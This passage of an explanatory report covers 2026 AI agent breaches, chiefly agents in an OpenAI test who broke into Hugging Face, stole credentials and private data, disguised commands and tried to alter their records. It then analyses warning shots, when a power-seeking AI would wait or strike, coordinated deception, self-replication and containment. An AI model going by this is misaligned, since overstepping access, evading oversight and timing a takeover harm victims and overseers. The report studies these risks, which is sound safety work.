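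Some of these agents used a different internal model. They regained administrator access to the package store with keys and code that earlier agents had left there. Like the invented shop's nightly job, these leftovers let the problem return after the agents that created them were gone.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

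For a week after 13 July, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could only lock the agents out of its own systems, while OpenAI could have switched them off but did not know they were responsible. If the agents had chosen a victim with weaker monitoring, they might have kept their access until at least 19 July. The model of harm before a stop has a single delay for detection, but here the operator detected the attack a week after the victim did.

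### What the companies replaced and what they could not undo

Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 areas of the package store that the agents had used for messages. It began rebuilding the affected servers, database and storage, and eventually removed the package store from that research environment. It also blocked ExploitGym from running.

OpenAI also had to deal with the models. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that the earlier sweep had missed. Finding that version took six days from the 23 July report, even though OpenAI owned all these systems and was actively looking for them.

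Hugging Face fixed the flaw that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports the findings of a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, with input from Hugging Face. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had scattered code from the benchmark across its systems. Staff struggled to tell this code from code that would keep an intruder's access hidden, so they rebuilt any system they were unsure about.

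Hugging Face could replace the stolen credentials but not take back private information. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and copied data from private datasets. They put some of the private data, partly encrypted, in public repositories on Hugging Face's site.

The damage was limited in other ways. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the public models and datasets it hosts, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. The agents changed one private code repository, but the change never reached the live system. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was still assessing whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

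### How far outsiders have checked the account

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, concentrating on the events of 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the intrusion of 19 July and OpenAI's response to the earlier warnings, so the public account of both comes from OpenAI. But OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings.

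METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR caught them making mistakes and uncritically adopting the attackers' point of view. It saw no sign that they were lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

The transcripts may not be reliable either. In about 7% of them, an agent disguised which command it was running, though all the cases METR found were small trials that were easy to spot. Many agents also wanted to edit or delete their records afterwards. METR found none that had succeeded but could not rule it out. Hugging Face's reconstruction has a similar limit, because it includes only the roughly 17,600 actions that could be recovered from logs on a system the agents had used.

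OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the text notes it. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its wording. These limitations cast little doubt on the main sequence of events, because Hugging Face and OpenAI reconstructed it from separate systems and found the same credentials and the same outside account.

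### Other breaches in 2026

Several other disclosures followed OpenAI's within three weeks. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One of these breaches had gone undetected for months. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Stopping the model would not have removed the package from those systems.

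On 5 August, Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and breached another company's systems. The same day, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an Anthropic model had created fake online identities to try to persuade a software developer to approve malicious code. If a developer agrees, the code enters the software with a person's approval, so an alarm that looks for unauthorised access may not detect it.

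In a milder case a few days later, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look for answers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to TechTarget, the model left its sandbox but did not break into another organisation.

TechTarget points out that several of these cases began with an unintended opening, such as an internet connection or a configuration error. An evaluator who leaves such an opening accidentally gives the model excess authority, as Crane did with his token. These models were being tested on their ability to break into systems, so they were unusually likely to notice the opening and use it.

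### How long the companies took

The delays in the two best-dated cases ranged from hours to months:

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: forbidden internet access noticed, to first theft of Hugging Face's secrets | About 26 May | 11 July | About 46 days |
| OpenAI: network alert, to first theft of Hugging Face's secrets | 27 June | 11 July | 14 days |
| Hugging Face: first theft of secrets, to locking out the agents | 11 July | 13 July | About 2 days |
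| Hugging Face: first theft of secrets, to its own disclosure | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI: agents locked out, to learning that they were probably its own | 13 July | 20 July | 7 days |
| OpenAI: first theft of Hugging Face's secrets, to its disclosure | 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI: alert about its own systems, to starting to stop the runs | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
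| Anthropic: earliest misconfigured test, to disclosure | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |

The time OpenAI took to disclose depends heavily on the starting point. On 13 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run used an exposed Hugging Face credential while looking for a file it needed. On 26 May, agents used other Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the company's site. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July attack. If the count starts from the first misuse of a Hugging Face credential, OpenAI's disclosure came after 69 days instead of ten.

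Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, has compiled a larger collection. Its ledger contained 59 publicly reported incidents by 30 October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). All took place between July 2025 and September 2026, and in each an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause, and 12% with the exact model and version.

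The 70 days measure how long companies took to tell the public, which can differ greatly from how long they took to stop the agent. Hugging Face locked out the agents three days before it disclosed the attack. A company may have good reason to wait, for instance until it has fixed a flaw that others could exploit. Hal Lonas, the chief technology officer of the identity verification company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days was too long, but he thought the right delay would depend on the type of incident and how long repairs take.

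The ledger counts public cases, and its vendor, Manifold, has a commercial interest in drawing attention to them. But the count may make the typical delay look too short, because it omits recent incidents that had not yet been disclosed. An incident that began on 1 September, for example, could appear in the October count only if somebody disclosed it within 60 days. Adding incidents with longer delays later would tend to raise the median.

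### The breaches nobody has found

These collections include only incidents that somebody eventually detected, so even if people stopped the agent in most of them, that is weak evidence of how often people stop agents overall. Suppose agents cause 100 breaches in a year. Eighty are noisy, and people find 90% of them. The other 20 are quiet, and people find only 10%. The public record then contains 72 noisy breaches and two quiet ones, so quiet breaches make up less than 3% of the record even though they are 20% of all breaches.

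The July attack was fairly conspicuous: agents overloaded a server, scanned a network and took thousands of actions against a company that was looking for signs of intrusion. Even so, OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after it had ended. The Anthropic breach that went undetected for months may be more like the cases missing from the record.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute all made their disclosures within about two weeks of OpenAI's, although at least one of Anthropic's breaches had happened months earlier. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted others to search their records or publish what they already knew, so the run of disclosures is not good evidence that agents suddenly became more dangerous that summer.

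The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. In some, agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR and Manifold count different things, so their totals can't simply be added. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models involved and their training data.

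Better investigations would explain the known cases more fully, but would not by themselves uncover unnoticed ones. A developer could estimate how many cases it is missing by examining a random sample of runs, including those that raised no alarm. This would work only where the records are complete and the agents could not alter them. Developers' own tests are probably easier to sample this way than agents' work at thousands of ordinary businesses.

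### How companies have responded

As its main change to incident response, OpenAI is defining which kinds of behaviour require staff to alert colleagues, and who has the authority to pause a model or isolate a system. These behaviours include attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. Somani and colleagues had found that clear thresholds were missing across the industry. Having them might have led the on-call staff to stop the test on 27 June.

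Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (23 November 2026) reports that several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. The banks are restricting which systems their agents can access, which credentials the agents hold, and how long and how much they can work. They are also strengthening the controls that keep passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, a sensible precaution given how many of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their transcripts.

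The banks are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created. Finding those processes would help with neutralisation as well as containment. Banks are also testing backup arrangements for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, so that they can shut down an agent without stopping the work. These backups reduce entrenchment, which makes it less disruptive to act on an alarm that may be false.

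Reuters relied on unnamed sources and did not report how well any of these measures work. No bank had suffered such an incident by then, so none had tested its controls in a real one. The new limits apply to the banks' own agents, whereas another company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some banks already block outside agents from customers' accounts, but they have to recognise an agent to block it, and one that logs in with a customer's stolen password may look like the customer.

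## Whether a moderately capable system would fail early enough to be stopped

Hugging Face noticed the agents that attacked it in July 2026 and locked them out, but only after they had done serious damage. If more dangerous AI systems also fail clumsily at first, people will have a chance to stop them and learn from what happened. Some AI safety researchers doubt that chance will come, because a system that wanted power and understood its own position would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to win.

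### The narrow-range argument

In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) counted an event as a warning shot only if it persuaded more than half of the people who were then sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). In his example, a system about as clever as a very clever politician tries to take over the world but conquers only North Korea before people stop it.

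Kokotajlo thought such an event unlikely because few levels of ability lie between a system too weak to do anything frightening and one too strong to fail, and because a system within that range would probably realise this and wait.

The more different systems people build, the more likely it is that at least one falls within even a narrow range. Suppose the range covers five points on some scale of ability, and each new model from a developer scores ten points more than the last. The chance that any of that developer's models falls within the range is then only 50%. With five such developers whose models' scores are unrelated, the chance that at least one model does is about 97%. Kokotajlo's argument therefore relies heavily on the second reason, that systems in the range would wait.

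He put the chance of a failed bid for power at about 5%. He imagined a system in the range that had little to gain from waiting, so it gambled on a plan with perhaps a 1% chance of success, got part of the way and failed. The 5% covers only that kind of scenario, not every way people might get a warning.

A reply attributed to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, was that Kokotajlo had set the bar for a warning shot too high, since even COVID-19 might not count as one for worse pandemics. According to the reply, there would be plenty of smaller failures that looked like malice, with AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. Kokotajlo accepted that events like these might persuade a tenth of sceptics and a series of them could gradually persuade most.

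Less reassuringly, the same reply predicted that people would gradually eliminate the other failures until only the patient, treacherous ones were left. Suppose 100 systems have bad goals, of which 90 act on them at once and ten wait. Each round of testing and retraining fixes 80% of the remaining impatient systems and none of the patient ones. After two rounds, fewer than four impatient systems remain, so visible failures have fallen by 96%. But all ten patient systems remain, and they now make up almost three quarters of the systems with bad goals. A fall in incidents could therefore mean either that the remaining systems are safe or that the remaining dangers are harder to see.

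Another respondent suggested that a dangerous system might disable itself by mistake. If it didn't understand that it was running on a particular machine, it might destroy the data centre it depended on, or see no reason to back itself up. Or it might seize resources only to control its own reward signal, then sit idle. The respondent called such flaws "safety valves" but gave only a 2–10% chance that one would disable a system and produce a warning shot. Kokotajlo pointed out that the system might disable itself before it had frightened anyone. Systems that routinely work with servers and accounts, as the July agents did, also seem less likely to misunderstand what they are running on.

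### When it pays to wait

A simple model can show when a system that wants power would act. Let S be the value it places on success, F the value of failure and W the value of waiting. If it estimates its chance of success as p, acting is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. It should therefore act when

p > (W − F)/(S − F)

With S = 100, F = 0 and W = 5, the system acts if it thinks its chance of success is above 5%. With W = 50, it needs a chance above 50%.

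The value of waiting depends on what the system expects to happen in the meantime. Suppose it would be certain to succeed if it acted a year from now. If it has a 50% chance of still being in use then, waiting gives it a 50% chance of success. That falls to 5% if its developer is about to replace it and it has only a 5% chance of lasting the year.

An early failure can come from a wrong estimate or from a lack of time:

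| System | Value of waiting | Chance needed to act | Estimated chance | True chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, expects to stay in use | 50 | 50% | 10% | 10% | Waits |
| Overestimates its chances | 50 | 50% | 60% | 10% | Acts, and fails nine times in ten |
| Accurate, expects replacement soon | 5 | 5% | 10% | 10% | Acts, and fails nine times in ten |

The system in the last row correctly predicts that it will probably fail, but it acts anyway because waiting would be worse for it. A system whose goals extend only an hour ahead would be in a similar position, because it would gain nothing by waiting longer than that.

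Even a system that estimates its chances accurately can fail. If its chances improve slowly and it acts as soon as they pass the threshold, it fails about half the time when W = 50 and about 95% of the time when W = 5. Waiting makes failure rare only if W is close to S, which would require the system to be nearly sure both that it would win later and that nobody would replace it first.

One proposal for making waiting more attractive is to make AI systems risk-averse, so that they prefer a modest reward for cooperating to a gamble on something much larger. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that risk aversion would matter when a rebellion has a real chance of failing, as it would for early systems. In the model, if a system judges outcomes by the square roots of the values above, the threshold rises from 5% to 22% when W = 5, and from 50% to 71% when W = 50.

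A commenter objected that the proposal would remove warning shots, because such a system would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that people could pay systems for convincing evidence that they or other systems were misaligned, which would provide a warning without the damage. For this to work, the system would have to trust people to pay, and people would have to be able to check the evidence, because a system that wanted the payment might invent a confession.

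### The most overconfident system acts first

If many systems want power, the most overconfident one is likely to move first. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, a blog post by the pseudonymous titotal (2024), names this idea after a video game player who charges into a fight before his team is ready. The post illustrates it with a simulation of 1,000 systems that all secretly plan to take over. Each system estimates how many years of preparation it needs for an 80% chance of victory. The correct answer is ten years, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two.

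Most of the systems' estimates are roughly right, but the lowest one determines when the first attack comes. In repeated runs, the first attack came most often after about 3.8 years. With ten systems, the most likely time was about 7.5 years, which is still too early. With only three, there was a reasonable chance that the first attack would come on time. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, so the chance that none is too low is one in eight with three systems and about one in 1,000 with ten.

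In a second simulation, developers released new systems over five years. As the systems improved, the preparation time they needed fell from ten years to one, and they estimated that time more accurately. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, from a system that had underestimated the time it needed by 7.6 years. The more capable systems were usually released too late to attack first.

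titotal chose these numbers for illustration and warns against treating them as predictions. The simulations also show when the first attack comes, not how much damage it does or whether it fails. A system that attacks after eight years instead of ten may still have a good chance of winning. titotal concedes that the argument would break down if AI abilities grew so quickly that a system went from harmless to unstoppable almost at once.

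The result also depends on the systems making independent mistakes. A thousand copies of a system that all made the same estimate would behave like one system. If 90% of the variation in the first simulation came from errors that all the systems shared, the first attack would come after about eight years on average, compared with about 3.5 if the errors were independent.

### Systems with similar goals

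In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger expects advanced AI systems to be much alike, because developers may copy a successful system, adapt it for other tasks or use it to help build the next one. He argues that the alignment of the first advanced system is critical because later systems will probably share it. If the first is deceptive and nobody notices during training, many others may be deceptive in the same way.

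Hubinger thinks such systems could coordinate to turn against people all at once, at the best moment for them. A coordinated attack would be harder to bungle and harder to recover from than one by a single system. Each system would also have less reason to fear replacement. In the model, suppose a system has only a 5% chance of still being in use when success becomes certain, but any replacement has an 80% chance of sharing its goals. The chance that some system with those goals is in use at that point is 5% + (95% × 80%) = 81%. If the system cares only whether its goals succeed, waiting is worth 81 instead of 5, so it waits.

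A critic in the same discussion doubted that similar software would lead to similar goals, because companies train systems further for very different tasks. Identical systems might also compete if each wanted something for itself, just as humans fail to coordinate despite being built much alike. Hubinger thought that further training would mostly point a general system at a particular task without changing what it was trying to achieve.

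Someone defending Hubinger's argument separated three abilities that might each improve gradually: seizing power, deceiving people and judging one's own chances. If systems learned to deceive and to judge their chances before they were able to seize power, the first to try would probably succeed. A mutiny can likewise surprise a captain even when discontent has grown slowly, because a sensible crew hides it until there are enough mutineers to take the ship.

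The critic accepted that this might be true of attempts to take over the world, but not of smaller deceptions, since people deceive one another all the time without being able to take over the world. Assuming that abilities grew smoothly and nobody had solved the problem in practice, the critic put the chance of an AI system doing something like embezzling money at 90%, of a major attack, such as blowing up a building while hiding the plan from everyone, at 60%, and of a failed attempt to take over the world at 20%. These were guesses, but the critic expected plenty of warnings and doubted that a failed takeover would be one of them.

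The order in which the three competences develop therefore matters, and good judgement might come late. titotal points out that a system would have to predict how people all over the world would react to its attack, and that experiments to find out would risk exposing it. It couldn't practise taking over the world the way it can practise small deceptions and learn from the results. It might still judge its chances well enough to see that they were poor, and then wait without knowing exactly when to act.

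### Accidents need no plan

These arguments for waiting apply to systems with a goal that people would try to stop, not to accidents. If the invented shop's agent had simply confused two addresses, it would have believed it was doing what the engineer asked, so it would have had no reason to hide the deletion or delay it until it was more capable. People can therefore expect accidents from systems at every level of ability.

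Accidents can still follow a consistent pattern. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog divides a model's error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

An AI system's "incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose an agent should delete 100 records. If it always deletes 110, its bias is 10, its mean squared error is 100 and its incoherence is 0. If it deletes 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average is right and its mean squared error is still 100, but its incoherence is 1. Anthropic likens consistent errors to classic misalignment and calls random errors a "hot mess".

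Comparing several runs would reveal the second agent's problem but not the first's, because the first would give the same wrong answer each time. But a consistent error doesn't by itself show that an agent has a bad goal, since an agent that reads the same wrong address from a file will also repeat its error.

Accidents give early warning only if people increase an agent's authority slowly enough to see them. Suppose an agent makes a serious error once in 10,000 tasks, and a company tests it on one task per account. A trial on 1,000 low-value accounts would have about a 90% chance of revealing no serious error, while a trial on 30,000 would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. If the company gives the agent access to every account after only the shorter trial, the first serious error could affect all of them.

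### What the 2026 breaches tell us

The breaches of 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that capable systems always behave well until they can avoid detection. The July agents broke into another company and left thousands of traces. British government testers also caught an Anthropic model using fake online identities. These incidents are closer to the smaller failures predicted in the reply attributed to Christiano than to a first, successful bid for power.

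The July agents didn't wait, but this is poor evidence of what a system that seeks power or has another longer-term goal would do. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored their test. An agent with that aim has little to gain from waiting, because its run will soon end. In the model, W is close to F, so even a small chance of success justifies acting.

The July attack gives some support to Hubinger's idea that similar systems can cooperate. Nearly all the attacking agents ran on one model, and they worked together, which made the attack more capable. But they didn't agree to wait for a better moment, and a group of 700 was probably easier to notice than a single agent.

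The absence of any known failed bid for power doesn't settle the matter either, because we would expect it whether no AI system yet has the goal of gaining power or some do but are waiting. Researchers would need evidence other than incident reports to tell these possibilities apart, such as studies of models' internal workings or tests that give models opportunities to misbehave that look safe to take.

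The accidental deletions at Replit and PocketOS are easier to interpret. They show that systems far too weak to threaten a country can destroy a company's data, and that a failure can come early in the history of AI but be too fast to stop.

### Whether people would learn from a stopped failure

Stopping a dangerous system helps only temporarily if people then build another like it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a warning would lead to enough change, and explain why in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

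Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies can't examine a model's failure the way NASA examined the Apollo 1 fire, which killed the spacecraft's crew of three in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire's probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. The pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. AI companies instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

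The July attack suggests that this is only partly true of failures involving excess authority. OpenAI could identify the flaws in its package store and replace it, much as NASA replaced its wiring. It was harder to explain why the agents kept attacking, and METR had to rely on reasoning the agents had written. A company can correct the access that allowed an incident without understanding the model. But if it does only that, a similar model may find another route, as happened when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

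Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a warning. They argue that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, would give no warning, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies might argue that a cleverer model would have seen through the trick.

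Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID-19 as their main historical example. Researchers still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance of one should have been enough to end the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous. Most of that research continued. titotal uses other examples to argue the opposite. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident greatly slowed the growth of nuclear power. People may react especially strongly to a new and frightening threat, such as an AI system that deliberately killed people.

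These examples show that large reactions are possible, but not that they address the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the United States also responded to the 2001 attacks by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse. A clumsy AI failure could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in government were already prepared to pursue one.

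The same event can also change people's beliefs about AI risk by very different amounts. Suppose two people agree that a disaster is 2.5 times as likely if the danger from AI is real as if it isn't. A sceptic who put the probability that the danger is real at 0.10% would raise that estimate only to about 0.25%, while someone who began at 10% would end up at about 22%. To bring the sceptic to 50%, the evidence would have to be about 1,000 times as likely if the danger were real as if it weren't.

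To be a convincing warning, a failure would probably have to show what the system was trying to do. Answering a forum question, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, Peter Barnett suggests that it would be enough to catch a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make it work, to an outside computer, if it got round security measures in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain. He acknowledges that by the time a model could do this, it might already have caused a catastrophe in some other way. A deleted database would be much weaker evidence, because an ordinary mistake can explain it.

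Even convincing evidence doesn't produce a law or a safety measure by itself. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* criticises people in AI safety who hope that a small disaster will win the argument for them, and argues that they would still have to build support for regulation. Preparation matters even more if the warning is ambiguous, because people will have to decide what it means while companies and governments are defending their earlier choices. Companies and governments could agree in advance which findings would require a pause, who would investigate, and what evidence would be enough to restart.

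## When a failure becomes unrecoverable

Gruetzemacher uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". Containment and recovery plans can help only when regaining control is costly but still possible.

A failure can become impossible to recover from in four ways. Copies of the system may be running beyond the reach of anyone who could stop them. Society may depend on the system too much to switch it off. The people with authority to act may lose the power or the will to do so. Or the damage may be permanent even if the system stops quickly. These can combine. For example, a government that depends on a system will be less willing to stop it.

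### Copies that spread faster than people remove them

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent putting a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights, the agent's code and the software it needs to run. Ending the processes on one computer, as Yue did with her email agent, would not stop an agent that had done this.

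A simple model shows how fast responders would have to work. Suppose the number of copies grows by a fraction g each day, and responders then remove a fraction r of them. If N copies are running today, the number tomorrow is

N × (1 + g) × (1 − r)

The number falls only if (1 + g)(1 − r) is below 1, which means r must be greater than g/(1 + g).

If g is 0.2, 100 copies become 120 by the end of the day. Responders have to remove more than 20 of those 120, or about 17%, to reduce the number of copies. If they remove 10% a day, the number doubles about every nine days. If they remove 25% a day, it falls by 10% a day.

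The next table shows the effect of delay when there are 100 copies at the start, g is 0.2 and responders remove 25% a day once they begin. A copy-day is one copy running for one day, a rough measure of how much harm the copies could do.

| Delay before removal begins | Copies at that point | Further days until less than one copy is left on average | Total copy-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 44 | About 1,000 |
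| 10 days | 619 | 62 | About 8,800 |
| 20 days | 3,834 | 79 | About 57,000 |
| 30 days | 23,738 | 96 | About 356,000 |

Waiting 30 days roughly doubles the length of the clean-up but multiplies the copy-days by about 350. The failure is still recoverable under the model's assumption that responders can remove a quarter of the copies, however many there are.

Suppose a team has only enough staff to remove 500 copies a day. Once there are more than 2,500 copies, the system adds more than 500 a day and the team can't keep up. Starting from 100 copies, the system passes 2,500 on day 18. A team that begins on day 17 eventually removes every copy, while one that begins a day later falls further behind unless it gets more help.

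The model leaves out many factors. Growth would slow as the system ran out of suitable machines. Removal would probably slow too, because responders would find the easiest copies first. An adversarial system might also change its methods once removal began. Averages are a poor guide to the end of a clean-up, when the outcome could depend on one dormant copy. If responders missed a single copy and stopped looking, it could grow back to 100 copies in 26 days at the same rate.

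Responders would know they were close to losing if the share of copies they removed each day fell towards g/(1 + g). To calculate that share, they need to know how many copies exist, including those they haven't found. Two teams could estimate this by searching separately. Suppose one finds 80 copies, the other finds 60, and 12 are on both lists. The first team found a fifth of the second team's copies, so its 80 are probably about a fifth of the total, which would be about 400. Together they have found 128, leaving about 270 unfound. The estimate would be too low if some copies were hidden from both teams.

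Recovery also depends on where the copies are. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable system has escaped but still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. Copies appearing on home computers, or in countries whose governments won't cooperate, would suggest that this period was ending.

### How well current systems can copy themselves

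Researchers have measured some of the skills that would determine g. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of its 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

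AISI cautioned that these tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. The models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install copies on new machines and to keep access to them. A real system would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, though it might be able to try again. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI had not yet seen evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

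Later experiments tested more of the process at once. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the AI safety group Palisade Research instructed several models to break into another computer on a controlled network and copy themselves to it. Some succeeded, copying both their weights and the software around them. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the doubts of cybersecurity expert Jamieson O'Reilly. The researchers had planted security flaws for the models to find, and he thought a company with even moderate monitoring would notice 100 gigabytes crossing its network with every new copy. Palisade is concerned that replication will become possible on cheaper hardware, where containment would be much harder.

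*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a self-spreading program built on a model that runs on a single graphics processor. Individual break-ins often failed, but the program's copies could keep trying, and it had no central point that people could shut down. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in 15 experiments, each lasting a week, on an isolated network of 33 machines, the program copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. Infected machines with suitable processors could also run the model for other copies, so the program might not have to send the whole model to every machine.

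These results give a very rough estimate of g. If the program grew steadily from one machine to about 21 in seven days, g was about 0.55, and responders would have had to remove more than 35% of the copies each day. But the network was deliberately vulnerable, so growth on real networks could be much slower. The researchers also did not try to make the program hard to detect. Ordinary measures such as patching flaws, isolating machines and revoking credentials would still have blocked its routes.

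The newest relevant results come from a hacking test, not a replication test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

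These studies are more informative about g than about r. They suggest that AI systems are getting better at the skills they would need to spread, but they don't show how quickly experienced people would find and remove those systems. In one real case, Hugging Face took about two days to lock out the agents that attacked it.

### Too useful to switch off

A failure can become unrecoverable without the AI system escaping, if people can't manage without it. Gruetzemacher uses the term "slow capture" for a loss of control that happens over years, as people rely on AI in more critical sectors, lose the skills to do the work themselves and let oversight weaken. One form of this is gradual disempowerment, an idea he takes from a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. People might become so dependent on AI that they lose control of their infrastructure, or can no longer collectively decide to switch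 the systems off.

Each step towards this could seem reasonable. A company that replaces slow human planners with a better AI system saves money, and its competitors then have to do the same. Governments and companies listen to people partly because they need their work, taxes and spending, so if AI did most of the work, people would have less bargaining power to reverse the change.

Suppose an AI system runs a country's food deliveries, and shops hold enough food for five days. At first, experienced planners could take over in two days. As planners retire, the handover takes a day longer each year. After three years it takes five days, and from then on switching the system off suddenly would leave the shops empty, even if the system is no more capable and no less obedient than it was at the start.

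The government could test how close it was to that point by switching the system off in one region for a day and measuring how well people coped. A widening gap between the time a handover takes and the time people can wait would be a warning. It could still be closed by storing more food or training planners while the system kept running. Dependence therefore rules out a sudden stop long before it rules out a gradual one. It becomes unrecoverable only if something, such as competition or a system that resists, also prevents people from withdrawing slowly.

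*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a broader version of this problem. In the usual, "decisive" account of existential risk from AI, a superintelligence suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity. In the paper's "accumulative" account, many smaller harms weaken society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood. Small failures can have disproportionate effects, and failures in one sector can spread to others and feed back into the sector where they began.

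Her example is set in 2035. AI has made propaganda more convincing, household devices less secure, surveillance more widespread and markets less stable. People trust institutions less and have fewer effective rights. An AI-driven cyberattack then causes blackouts on three continents, and society is too weak to cope. This could happen without any obvious turning point. Suppose a society can at first withstand a shock of size 100 but loses 5% of that capacity every year. After ten years it can withstand only about 60, so a shock of 70 would cause a collapse.

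In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) makes a related argument that doesn't rely on an AI takeover. He assumes that power remains spread across many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. Catastrophe could still result if harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment made one another much worse. He claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

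The hardest step to support in both arguments is the last one, from a severe crisis to one people never recover from. Societies also repair themselves and learn from smaller shocks, so their capacity need not keep falling. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers have not yet found reliable signs that a society is approaching a threshold. It would be reasonable to track whether ordinary disruptions, such as a failed payment system or a regional blackout, take longer to repair each year.

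### Losing the power or the will to act

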